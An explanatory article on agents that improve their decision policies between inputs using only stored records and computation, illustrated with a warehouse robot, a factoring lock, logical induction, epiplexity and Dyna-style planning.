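# Agents that improve their own policies between inputs without new data, and why their behaviour may surprise

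## What counts as improving a policy between inputs

Some artificial agents can change how they will act without receiving any new input. For example, a warehouse robot has one stored route from the depot to the loading dock, which takes ten minutes. On separate errands, it has also driven from the depot to a storage bay and from the bay to the dock, but never one leg straight after the other. Overnight, while the robot charges, its processor works through the logs of those trips. When the first order comes in the next morning, the robot drives to the dock via the bay, a route nobody has seen it take.

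The robot received no new data overnight, such as a new map from an engineer or a sensor reading of a new gap in the shelves. But it used its logs and some hours of computing time to improve its policy, and by morning the previous day's description of it ("takes the long way round") was no longer true.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, has for decades used methods that improve a policy between inputs. More recently, some language-model agents, which use the kind of model behind chatbots to carry out tasks, have been built to rework their own notes or train on their own answers. People who work on AI safety care about such methods because testers want the agent that runs to be the same one that passed the test.

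The robot did what specialists call stitching, which *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as combining parts of different trajectories (recorded sequences of situations and actions) into new trajectories that the data did not contain. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that give each situation a value and pass those values backward can sometimes stitch, because a leg that ends somewhere good gets credit even if the rest of that trip was wasted. A Decision Transformer, which learns by imitating sequences that actually occurred, is weaker at stitching and may not produce a combination that no single recorded trip contains. So two robots with the same logs and the same night to compute could take different routes in the morning if they use different methods.

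### Policy, record and input

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it has observed. In most current systems the rule is stored largely in a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it can be stored elsewhere. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write policies for interactive tasks, defines a policy as a decision rule that uses observations and whatever it has retained from earlier interaction. In that benchmark, the rule is written as a Python program. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define a language agent's policy in terms of the underlying model and its context, which includes instructions and memory.

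The wide reading matters because an agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, for example if it writes "try the way through the bay first" in a file that it reads at the start of every shift. Agent memory here means text or files that an agent writes and reads again in later sessions. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* lists such text alongside another form of memory, fine-tuning, which uses further training to put new information or skills into the weights.

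An input is anything that reaches the agent from outside, such as a camera image, a request, a reward or a correction. The record is the observations, logs and notes that the agent already holds.

Developers usually train a policy, freeze it, test the frozen version and then deploy it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues explain in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that this order assumes the system carries no information from one interaction to the next. Every copy would then give the same distribution of outputs for a given input, whoever asks and whenever they ask, so a test of the released version would apply to all the copies in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this assumption is rapidly ceasing to be true, since products already keep memory across sessions and researchers are working on systems that alter their weights after release. The robot's policy also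 changes after the test, during its night on the charger.

Pacchiardi and colleagues write a system's output as a draw from a distribution that depends on the current input and on the system's internal state, which includes its memories and weights. A policy here is that rule with the internal state held fixed at one moment. The robot's state on Tuesday morning differs from its state on Monday evening, and the same order for the same dock now sends it down a different aisle, so its policy has changed. One could instead define the policy as the function from the robot's entire history to its next action. That function is the same on both days, because the robot's software, including the night shift, is one fixed program. This definition is mathematically correct but not much use to a tester.

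### The update written out

A between-input update is a lasting change of the policy that an agent makes after one input and before the next, using only what it already holds. As a formula:

new policy = U(old policy, record, amount of computation, random numbers)

U stands for the update procedure, which may be a route-finding program, a training algorithm, or a standing instruction to a language model to tidy its notes. The procedure starts from the old policy and works with the record. Computation is listed separately because one hour and eight hours of work on the same logs can produce different policies. Random numbers determine such things as which trips the robot replays first. Together, the procedure, old policy, record, computation and random numbers fully determine the new policy.

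Many updates also use an internal world model, which predicts what the agent's actions would lead to, and a judge, which is whatever scores the agent's own candidate ideas. The agent has both before the update begins, so they come with the old policy and the record and don't need to be listed separately.

U does not take the next observation as an input, which sets it apart from the more general formulas in the literature. Gao and colleagues define a self-evolving strategy as a function of the current agent, its latest trajectory and a feedback signal, which can come from the environment or from the agent itself, for example from its own confidence. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' formula, the internal state changes in response to the input received, the output produced and the environment's feedback. Both formulas allow for new information, while U covers only the cases without it.

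*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) offers a closer match. It treats planning of any kind as a procedure that takes a model of the environment and a policy, and returns a policy that is better according to that model. The paper also defines a class of models in which the ranking is reversed, so that the policy that does as well or better in the model does as well or worse in the real environment. "Improving" therefore means improving by the agent's own measure. If the passage through the bay has a door that staff lock on Tuesdays, and the logs contain no Tuesdays, the robot has still carried out a between-input update, though a bad one.

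### The three tests

A change counts if it lasts, if it happens between inputs, and if nothing from outside enters while it happens.

A change lasts if it is still in place when the next input arrives. Gao and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition, which requires a persistent effect on the policy and excludes the passing effect of following an instruction. A change to the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting change. The survey describes a method by Acikgoz and colleagues in which an agent spots a test question it is unsure of, generates one synthetic training example, makes a small adjustment to its parameters, and then resets them, so the change doesn't last. The line in the robot's notes file left the weights as they were, but it changes the robot's behaviour until something overwrites it. A change need not be permanent to count, so if the robot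 drops the new route a week later, it still had a different policy for that week.

"Between inputs" can mean half a second or a whole night. It also covers work that a person starts. If an operator presses a button marked "review logs", that press is the last input, and the computation that follows counts as between inputs. In this respect the definition is looser than that of Gao and colleagues, who want a self-evolving agent to have some means of starting its own exploration or learning. Here, an update that runs every night on a timer set by the manufacturer counts even though the agent didn't initiate it. Their survey also sorts methods by whether the change happens during a task or between tasks. That is a different distinction, because a single task may contain hundreds of inputs, and an agent can revise its policy between any two of them.

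The last condition, that nothing enters from outside, causes most of the disputes. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay on how far an AI's abilities and its alignment carry over to new situations, Steven Byrnes describes a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out with more and better permanent knowledge of mathematics, though nobody passed them any data. Byrnes separates two ways of judging an idea: by new external evidence, and by internal discernment, which covers plausibility, consistency and fit with what one already knows. The condition excludes the first and allows the second. In practice, one can ask whether the update would have been the same if the agent had been cut off from all outside information immediately after its last input.

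### Neighbouring kinds of change

Several familiar processes look like a between-input update from some angle. The table sets each against the tests, with the robot as the example.

| Kind of change | What changes | Does it last? | Between inputs? | Anything new from outside? | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-input update | The policy | Yes | Yes | No | The robot finds the way through the bay overnight and keeps it |
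| Reasoning within one answer | Only the present decision | No | No, it happens while the agent handles an input | Only the input in hand | The order arrives, the robot compares routes, drives, and discards the comparison |
| In-context learning | Behaviour within one session | Until the session ends | No, it follows the inputs as they come | Yes, examples or messages | A worker says "avoid aisle 4", and the robot does so until the end of the shift |
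| Online learning from fresh experience | The policy | Yes | It can be | Yes | The robot meets a blocked aisle and marks it down at once |
| A developer's retraining | The policy, by the developers' decision | Yes | It can be | Yes, data, labels or code | Engineers install a new version |
| Recursive self-improvement | The procedure U itself | Yes | It can be | Sometimes | The robot rewrites its route-finding program, so that later nights' work goes faster |

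People most often confuse policy updates with reasoning within one answer, because the computation can be identical. *Learning When to Think* (2026) offers a clear way to distinguish the two. In its method, an environment step brings a new observation and a reward, while a refinement step processes the current observation again. Three refinements are three passes over a single decision, with the state of the world and the available observation unchanged. The agent thinks for longer before it acts, but its rule for acting need not change.

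Reinforcement learning makes a matching distinction between decision-time planning and background planning. Alver and Precup explain that a decision-time planner runs its model forward from the current situation, picks an action, and then usually discards the computed values. A background planner stores value estimates and keeps improving them with simulated experience, often for many situations other than the present one, so that the agent only has to look up the answer when one of those situations arises. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that a background planner often seeks to "improve itself with a model when not interacting with the real environment". Only background planning passes the tests, but the engineering difference between the two is small. If a decision-time planner saves its conclusions and uses them to guide later decisions,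 the agent now changes its policy. One common way to do this is distillation, which trains a policy to give immediately the answer that a longer computation reached.

In-context learning happens when examples or corrections in a language model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time) alter its later replies. Pacchiardi and colleagues place this at the lowest of their three levels of continual learning, where the weights stay fixed and information builds up over a session but is lost when the session ends. The next level adds an external store that survives from session to session, and the top level lets the system's parameters change. In-context learning normally fails the third test as well as the first, since the examples come from somebody else. A model that keeps writing in its own context window between its reply and the user's next message is a borderline case.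 If the window survives, the next reply can be different, so this can fairly be called a between-input update, though a very short-lived one. Longer-lived updates are of more interest.

Online learning from new experience is easy to distinguish in theory from between-input updating, but the two are hard to separate in a running agent. When the robot finds aisle 4 blocked and lowers its estimate of every route through that aisle, a new observation caused the change. If it replays last month's trips that night using the lowered estimate and finds that another route is now best, the replay is a between-input update. Many agents do both continually, sometimes running the same code on experience from different sources. The definition therefore applies to individual changes, because one agent may go through several kinds in an hour.

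A developer's retraining also changes a policy permanently, often between inputs to the agent, but people outside the agent choose the data and decide when to release the new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from their account of continual learning because the releases lack continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. The developers know that the policy has changed and can repeat their tests before release.

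Recursive self-improvement means improving the process that does the improving. The warehouse robot applied the same U on Monday night as on every night before, and it could do so for years without U getting any better. Gao and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that repeatedly modifies its own Python code, as an example of recursive self-improvement. An agent that rewrites U using only what it already holds improves recursively and without new data, but a self-rewriting agent may also rely on fresh test results from outside at every round. Finding a shorter route to the dock did not make the robot better at finding routes, which is a reason to be careful about treating any self-directed improvement as the start of a runaway process, as writers on AI risk sometimes do.

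### Hard cases

An agent that improves its policy by reading old logs counts as improving it between inputs, because the logs arrived before the last input. This is true even if the agent has never read or used them before.

A policy change made by consulting a built-in simulator also passes. Byrnes's model case is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It contains a chess simulator with a fixed checkmate detector, so it has an endless supply of correct verdicts without any outside source. Chess is unusually easy in this respect because the program contains the rules of the real game, whereas a warehouse has no such rule book. In *EnvACE* (2026), one policy both chooses actions and generates the environment's responses to them, then trains on the resulting sequence. No external environment responds during this rehearsal. If an agent did this overnight on tasks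 it already had, and scored the outcomes itself, it would pass all three tests, and the quality of its policy would depend on how well it had imagined the responses. A change made by consulting a simulator that somebody else runs and updates with the morning's traffic would fail, because the simulator's replies contain new information.

Proof checkers, which confirm whether a formal proof is correct, are harder to classify. The verdict of a checker such as Lean, the best-known example, seems to count as computation, although one can argue that it is an input because the checker is a separate piece of software, the agent did not have the answer beforehand, and the answer works just like a reward. The verdict follows entirely from the rules of logic and the proof that the agent submitted. Nothing that happened in the world since the last input could have changed it, and a patient agent could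 have worked through the same steps by hand. The result would be the same if the checker were installed inside the sealed building. Multiplication on a pocket calculator counts as computation for the same reason. Byrnes adds that humans built the whole of modern mathematics without proof checkers, by relying on their own sense of what holds together, so a checker is a convenience that only some updates have.

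By the same reasoning, running code also qualifies, as long as the program uses only files the agent already has. If the program downloads a package, queries a database that other people edit, or reads a thermometer, the agent has received data from outside. A program that measures its own running time is, strictly speaking, observing the physical machine, though this is a minor exception. Test cases that a colleague wrote this morning and put in the agent's folder are clearly an input, even if the agent runs them on its own processor.

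Rewriting notes counts as improving a policy whenever the agent will read the notes again. Gao and colleagues describe several systems that do this. ExpeL turns records of past attempts into general rules that guide later ones, and Mem0 decides which facts to add, which to merge and which contradictory ones to delete. Deletions count too, so an agent that removes "the bay is closed for stocktaking" from its notes because the line looks out of date has changed its policy, just as if it had written a new instruction.

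Searching the web does not count as improving a policy between inputs, because the page reaches the agent after the last input, even if the agent chose the query and the page is ten years old. Byrnes writes that in many fields a researcher need not take new measurements, because the data is already in published papers that nobody has analysed properly. An agent that downloaded a thousand of those papers last week and works through them tonight makes a between-input update. If it fetches them tonight, it does not, though its conclusions could be identical word for word. An operator can check this distinction, because a network log shows whether anything came in.

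A robot that improves by using messages from other machines is not improving between inputs, because those messages are inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues count everything external to a system as its environment, including other AI systems. If two robots swap logs at midnight, each has received an input. If we treat the whole fleet as a single agent, however, the exchange is internal, like the talk among the mathematicians in their building. Both readings are defensible, so anyone who claims that an agent changed "by itself" should say what the agent includes.

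### New to the agent and new to its developers

"No new data" means that no data has arrived since the last input. The developers may never have seen the data the agent already has. Suppose the manufacturer tested the robot in a mock warehouse in spring and then sold it. By autumn the robot has stored data from six months of trips through a customer's building, and its makers have never looked at any of it. When the robot works through those trips overnight, it is using old data that would be almost entirely new to the people who tested it.

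The delay can be long. The robot might log the leg to the bay in March and the leg to the dock in April, but combine them only in September, on the first night its procedure happens to take up both. An engineer who searches September's inputs for the cause will not find it there. Pacchiardi and colleagues also note that instances of one released system diverge because they meet different users, tasks and tool outputs. Two robots with the same U in different buildings end up with different policies, and even two with identical logs may do so if their random numbers differ.

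A chess program that starts with the rules and no recorded games is the opposite case. Its developers have every fact that it has, and could in principle have run the same computation before anyone switched it on. If it then plays a move they did not expect, it is because they had not run that computation. The robot may surprise its makers for the same reason, or because they had never seen the customer's logs. More computation before release would remedy the first problem, and access to the logs would remedy the second.

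## How computation alone can improve a policy, and what it cannot supply

The warehouse robot found a better route during its night on the charger without gaining any new facts, which seems puzzling. In the 2024 review article *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asks the more general question of how elements already in a mind can yield new knowledge. A person who works out an answer with her eyes shut has in one sense gained no information, but in another she has clearly learned something, because she can now answer a question she couldn't answer an hour ago.

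### Building knowledge on demand

Lombrozo gathers examples from people and machines. To work out which way the last of three interlocking gears turns, most people picture the gears moving. Students who explain a text to themselves learn more than students who don't, with the largest gains on problems that go beyond the text. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, answered that 420 is not 60% of 700, then multiplied 0.60 by 700 to show its working and corrected itself without any feedback.

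Lombrozo's explanation is that the form in which a mind holds knowledge limits what it can do with it. For example, it is easier to see whether a number is even when it is written in Arabic numerals than in Roman numerals, and methods of addition that work on one form may not work on the other. She calls these the accessibility conditions of a representation. Similarly, a driver may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, but still turn in because she has never put the two facts together. Once she has, she holds a third piece of knowledge, "not this car park today", which can affect where she parks.

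Suppose a robot has logged that the trip from the depot to the bay takes three minutes and the trip from the bay to the dock takes four. Its driving software looks up a stored route for each order, and the only stored route from the depot to the dock takes ten minutes. The robot can find a seven-minute route without new data by combining the two log entries. Lombrozo cites work by Prystawski and colleagues that found something similar in language models. Reasoning step by step helps when the training data came in small clusters of related facts, so that the model has to link facts that never appeared together.

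Lombrozo argues that minds don't draw every conclusion as soon as the facts arrive because a belief has endless consequences, memory and processing time are limited, errors spread from one conclusion to the next, and nobody knows in advance which conclusions will matter. Limited minds therefore do better to build usable representations when they need them. For example, a warehouse with only 30 stops has more than a billion possible sets of errands, and tomorrow's orders will require a few dozen of them. A mind with unlimited resources and no uncertainty about its future needs could work out the consequences of each observation immediately, so it would learn nothing more by thinking later.

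### The apparent proof that it is impossible

Information theory seems to rule all this out. In Claude Shannon's theory, the mutual information I(X;W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W, on average. Let W be some source in the world, X the data that an agent has collected about it, and Y anything the agent computes from X, with or without the help of random numbers. The data processing inequality then states:

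I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that X and Y jointly carry about W in either order:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

Y depends on W only through X, so Y adds no information about W once X is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(W;Y) is at most I(W;X).

Now let W be the warehouse, X the robot's old policy together with its record, and Y the new policy. No update procedure can give the new policy information about the warehouse that was not already in the old policy or the record.

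Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the conflict to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. The inequality is correct, but Shannon's measure counts everything such an observer could get out of the data. By that measure, the robot already had the short route on Monday evening, because the logs determined it. The measure does not distinguish between having the information that implies a conclusion and having worked out the conclusion.

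Kolmogorov complexity, the other standard measure of information, also ignores the computation needed to produce an object. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and a transformation f can raise it by no more than the length of f plus a constant: K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Finzi and colleagues apply this to the chess program AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, so by this measure the trained network contains almost no information, even though it takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. Producing the network from that short description takes thousands of hours on specialised hardware.

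### A lock that opens to a factor of 8051

A small example shows what computation can and can't do. A lock takes a two-digit code and has a label with the number 8051. The agent knows that 8051 is the product of two primes and that the larger one opens the lock, but it hasn't worked out the factors. It has one attempt, and a random guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

To factor the number, the agent can look for two squares whose difference is 8051. The square root of 8051 is a little under 90, so 90 is the first candidate. 90² is 8100, which is 49 too many, and 49 is 7². So:

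8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

The agent enters 97 and the door opens. Its policy for this lock has improved from a 1% success rate to 100%, although the agent has received no new input since it read the label.

The data processing inequality still holds. In a corridor of such locks, each with its own label, every label fixes its code, so the mutual information between labels and codes is at its maximum before the agent does any arithmetic. Factoring leaves that mutual information unchanged, but it changes which keys the agent presses.

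If the installer had set the code by tossing coins and put an unrelated number on the label, the mutual information would be zero. No amount of computation would change that, and the agent's chance of opening the lock would stay at 1 in 100. Most real problems are closer to a mixed case. Suppose the installer factored 8051 and then tossed a coin to decide whether 83 or 97 should open the lock. Calculation can raise the agent's chance from 1% to 50%, but no higher.

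In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction using the example of someone predicting a computer's output. She may be unsure because the input depended on a coin toss she didn't see, which they call empirical uncertainty. Or she may know exactly what the program does, such as check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have had time to work out the answer. They call this logical uncertainty. Thinking in isolation can and should change her beliefs about the digit, but it cannot tell her how the coin landed.

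### Probabilities that change through thinking

Ordinary probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. The label and the laws of arithmetic together imply that 97 is the code, so an agent certain of the label must be certain of 97 before doing the calculation. The blind guesser breaks this rule by giving 97 a probability of only 1%. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker form of consistency for limited reasoners.

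Good later gave the name "dynamic probability" to a probability that can change through thinking alone, with no new empirical evidence. His 1977 essay on the subject was partly about computer chess, where the whole position is in view and yet a player's estimate of her chances moves as she analyses it. The lock shows the same movement in miniature if the agent reasons about the code in stages:

| What the agent has worked out | Codes left | Chance of opening the lock |
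|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 1% |
| The larger factor must exceed the square root of 8051, about 89.7 | 10 (90 to 99) | 10% |
| A prime of this size is odd and does not end in 5 | 4 (91, 93, 97 and 99) | 25% |
| 91 = 7 × 13, 93 = 3 × 31 and 99 = 9 × 11 | 1 (97) | 100% |

An agent that has to stop after narrowing the code to the numbers from 90 to 99 still does ten times better than one that never started.

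We still need a standard for judging whether one unfinished state of belief is better than another. The usual defence of the probability rules is the Dutch book argument, which says that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose money. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, citing Ellery Eells, this argument demands too much here. A bookmaker who has factored 8051 can pay the blind guesser a cent for a ticket that pays one dollar if 97 is a factor, and collect the dollar. To be safe from every such bookmaker, the agent would have to know all of mathematics.

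The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this difficulty in a 1967 paper, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. Garrabrant and colleagues list him among those who relax the rule about implications, so that a person has to respect an implication only once she has proved it. This is much more realistic, because it permits the guesser's 1% and also requires certainty after the calculation. But it doesn't specify what she should believe before then. If she is bound only by what she has proved so far, she may put 90% on code 12 until she notices that 12 isn't prime. Garrabrant and colleagues describe Hacking's methods as close in spirit to their own but "ultimately unsatisfactory".

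### Logical induction

Logical induction is an attempt to fill that gap. It models a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. These theorems count as computation rather than input, for the same reason that a proof checker's results do.

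Traders buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, across all assignments of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A logical inductor is a market that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit, where "efficient" means that the time to compute the strategy for day n grows no faster than some power of n. This test is weaker than the Dutch book test because the reasoner only has to withstand bookmakers who compute efficiently, rather than ones who know everything, and a one-off loss to one of them doesn't count.

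According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), the market can give sensible prices even to sentences that nobody can prove or refute, whereas a market that paid only on proof would price the chance of a proof. A trader that notices that a sentence and its negation together cost 80 cents can buy both and profit without knowing which is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists and that a computer can run it. Each day their algorithm combines the strategies of a growing list of traders, giving less weight to those further down the list and capping what each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The combined trader's total gain is therefore at most one dollar, so it never exploits the market. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would too,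 so no efficient trader can.

Several guarantees follow from this one condition:

- The probability of each sentence settles down over time, and the final probabilities are fully consistent with one another.
- If someone can efficiently write down a list of theorems, the reasoner comes to give the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n, even if a proof would take far longer to find.
- If the truth of a series of statements looks random to every efficient method, the reasoner learns the right frequency. It gives about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if such digits really are hard to predict.

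The guarantee about lists of theorems matters most for policies. For example, a program might take a very long time to run and always output 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor learns the pattern from cases that have finished and applies it to cases that haven't. An agent could therefore act on a well-founded expectation about a computation long before completing it, much as an experienced chess player rejects a move without following every line to the end.

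The guarantees hold only eventually, a serious weakness that Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. No computable function can bound how long the reasoner will take to become nearly certain of a given theorem. If one existed, we could decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting for the computed time and checking the price, but no general procedure can decide this. The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". It also cannot direct its effort at a question that somebody needs answered. Logical induction therefore shows that beliefs can improve through computation alone in a principled way, but the algorithm is too slow for a robot that must reach the loading dock by morning.

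### Measuring what a limited observer can extract

Logical induction concerns what to believe partway through a calculation. Finzi and colleagues ask how much there is to learn from a body of data for an observer with a fixed amount of computation. Their measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), starts from the cost of describing the data with a program. Among all the programs P that can make probabilistic predictions about the data X within a time limit T, one chooses the program P\* that makes this sum as small as possible:

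length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data given the program's predictions. The length of P\* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can learn. The second term for P\* is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to that observer. A string of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every string is equally likely") predicts it as well as any other program. The string 010101… has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. In the robot's logs, the network of passages would count as structure, and the few seconds lost whenever someone steps into an aisle would count mostly as noise.

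Both quantities depend on the time limit, and computation can increase them. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a fixed program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. The output has no more Shannon information than the seed, but nearly every bit of it looks random to any observer who cannot undo the program in reasonable time. A deterministic step can therefore provably increase time-bounded information, though in this case it adds noise rather than structure.

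Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to study when computation creates structure. In each automaton, a fixed rule updates a row of on-or-off cells all at once, setting each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They took random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly and there was little to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, because the output was effectively random to them. With rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost identical and took the same amount of computation to run. So the amount of computing an agent does overnight is a poor guide to how much it will learn,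 which depends greatly on what it computes.

The order in which data arrives also matters, another effect that Shannon's measure rules out. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two primes and their product. A model that sees 83 and 97 first can predict 8051 by multiplying, while one that sees 8051 first has to factor it to predict the primes. The difference is slight with small numbers, but with primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying takes a moment and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a practical amount of time.

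One experiment compared models trained on records of human chess games, with either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity, which fits the hypothesis that the harder task leads a model to learn a richer representation of the board. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets.

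Epiplexity is a new measure, and some parts of the case for it are stronger than others. The theorems about pseudorandom strings rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The easiest way to estimate epiplexity is a heuristic based on how far and how long a model's prediction error falls during training, and the more rigorous method usually takes two to ten times as long. High epiplexity also does not guarantee a better policy. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure helps with any particular task. For example, a robot could spend the night learning the cleaning staff's shift patterns in great detail without getting any faster at reaching its dock.

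### What computation cannot supply

An agent's computation cannot supply facts that its record does not imply. Suppose staff lock a bay door on Tuesdays, and a robot's logs cover no Tuesdays. If nothing else in the record bears on the lock, then by the data processing inequality no amount of replay can reveal it. But if the record includes a staff rota that lists stocktaking in the bay every Tuesday, the record may imply the closure, and the robot could infer it by processing the record thoroughly overnight. It is often hard to tell which case applies without going through the record oneself.

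Computation can still improve how an agent acts when it lacks a fact. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the door will be open. If it is, the trip via the bay takes seven minutes. If it isn't, the robot drives three minutes to the bay, three minutes back, and then ten by the old route, which makes sixteen. With p as the probability that the door is open, the expected time via the bay is:

7p + 16(1 − p) = 16 − 9p

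This is less than ten minutes when p is more than two-thirds. Overnight, the robot can work out that threshold and whether a quick look at the door on an earlier errand would be worth the detour, but it can't work out whether the door is open without looking.

Calculation also carries forward errors in the record. If a faulty clock logged the leg from the bay to the dock as four minutes when it really took nine, the route via the bay will seem to take seven minutes when it really takes twelve. The robot will then replace a ten-minute route with a slower one, even though its arithmetic is correct. Lombrozo notes that even deduction guarantees a true conclusion only from true premises. The risk grows with the number of entries a conclusion depends on. If each entry is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that all fifty entries behind a plan are correct.

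An agent can find some errors by thinking, because they conflict with something else in its record. Lombrozo describes a study in which people unknowingly assessed arguments they had made earlier, and rejected their own invalid ones about two-thirds of the time. The robot might likewise notice that all the other trips along that leg took nine minutes. If it had only two entries and they conflicted, it would know that one was wrong but not which one. Thinking cannot reveal an error that is consistent with all the agent's other information.

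Even when the record does imply the answer, the agent may not have time to calculate it, and the time needed depends heavily on the method. The search for two squares factored 8051 at the first attempt. For 8057, which is 7 × 1151, the same search takes 490 attempts, while dividing by primes in turn finds a factor at the fourth division. That second method needs 23 divisions for 8051. An agent that doesn't yet know the factors can't be sure which method will be quicker, so it must also use some of its limited time to choose one.

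Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, asked in 1967 for an extension of it that would account for the resources thinking uses. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical induction does not provide one. In practice, a designer sets a limit, such as the hour the first orders come in, and the robot drives whatever route it has found by then.

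## Improving against a simulator, fixed rules or a proof checker

In 1990, Richard Sutton described Dyna, a reinforcement learning design that lets an agent keep learning between real actions. A Dyna agent acts, observes what happens, and adjusts its estimate of how good the action was. It also records the outcome in a world model, which in the simplest version is a table of what followed each action in each situation. Before its next real action, it picks a situation and an action from the table at random, looks up what followed, and adjusts its estimate as if the same thing had just happened again. The designer decides how many of these imagined steps the agent takes between two real ones.

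Real and imagined steps use the same rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. The action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the new estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate in each update. A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The robot doesn't need discounting, so γ is 1 here.

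If the robot loses one point per minute of driving, the old route from the depot to the dock has a value of −10. The robot has no estimates yet for reaching the dock via the bay, so both legs start at a pessimistic −20. With α = 1, imagining the leg from the bay to the dock changes its value to −4. Imagining the leg from the depot to the bay then gives −3 + (−4) = −7. Since −7 is better than −10, the robot will head for the bay in the morning, without having made a new trip.

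The order of the imagined steps matters. If the robot happens to replay the depot leg first, it gets −3 + (−20) = −23, and the route looks even worse than before until the robot returns to that leg. Designers also usually choose a smaller α, because a single logged trip may be unusual. With α = ½, and with the bay leg first in each pass, the values move like this:

| Passes over the two legs | Bay to dock | Depot to dock via the bay | Route the robot would take |
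|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 | Old route (−10) |
| 1 | −12 | −17.5 | Old route |
| 2 | −8 | −14.3 | Old route |
| 3 | −6 | −11.6 | Old route |
| 4 | −5 | −9.8 | Via the bay |
| Many | −4 | −7 | Via the bay |

The estimates improve steadily, but the robot's driving stays the same through the first three passes and changes all at once on the fourth.

Sutton and Andrew Barto measure the benefit of imagined steps in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Their agent has to cross a maze of 47 squares and receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. It needed about 25 trips to find a near-optimal path without imagined steps, about five trips with five imagined steps after each real one, and about three with 50. Without imagined steps, the agent learned only about the last move before the goal on its first trip, and about roughly one more square on each later trip. With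 50 imagined steps, it passed the value of the goal backward through its table, and halfway through its second trip it already had a good policy for most of the maze.

### When a better-looking choice is really better

The robot compared one new choice with its old policy and switched. The policy improvement theorem, which goes back to work by Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard in the 1950s and 1960, gives the conditions under which such a switch is safe. Let v(s) be the true value of following the old policy from situation s, and let q(s, a) be the true value of taking action a once and following the old policy after that. Let π′ be the new policy. Then:

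if q(s, π′(s)) ≥ v(s) in every situation s, then v′(s) ≥ v(s) in every situation s

where v′ is the true value of following the new policy throughout. In words, if it never hurts to take the new policy's choice once and then go back to the old ways, it never hurts to follow the new policy all the time.

The proof starts with the old policy and replaces only its first choice with the new policy's. By assumption, the value doesn't fall. The same assumption applies in the next situation, so one can replace the second choice too, then the third, and so on. In the limit, every choice is the new policy's and the value has not fallen. Howard's policy iteration uses the theorem repeatedly. Each round works out the current policy's values, then switches to the action that looks best in each situation. In a problem with finitely many situations and actions, this ends at a policy that no other policy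 beats.

The theorem requires the values to be accurate. Suppose each of the robot's estimates could be wrong by up to two minutes. The way through the bay, listed at −7, might be −9, and the old route, listed at −10, might be −8. Switching would then make the trip a minute longer. In general, if every estimate is within ε of the truth, a choice that looks better can be worse by almost 2ε, and an agent that makes many choices on one trip can lose that much at each of them. A learned world model is one source of such errors. A board-game program doesn't have this source of error because it contains the exact rules.

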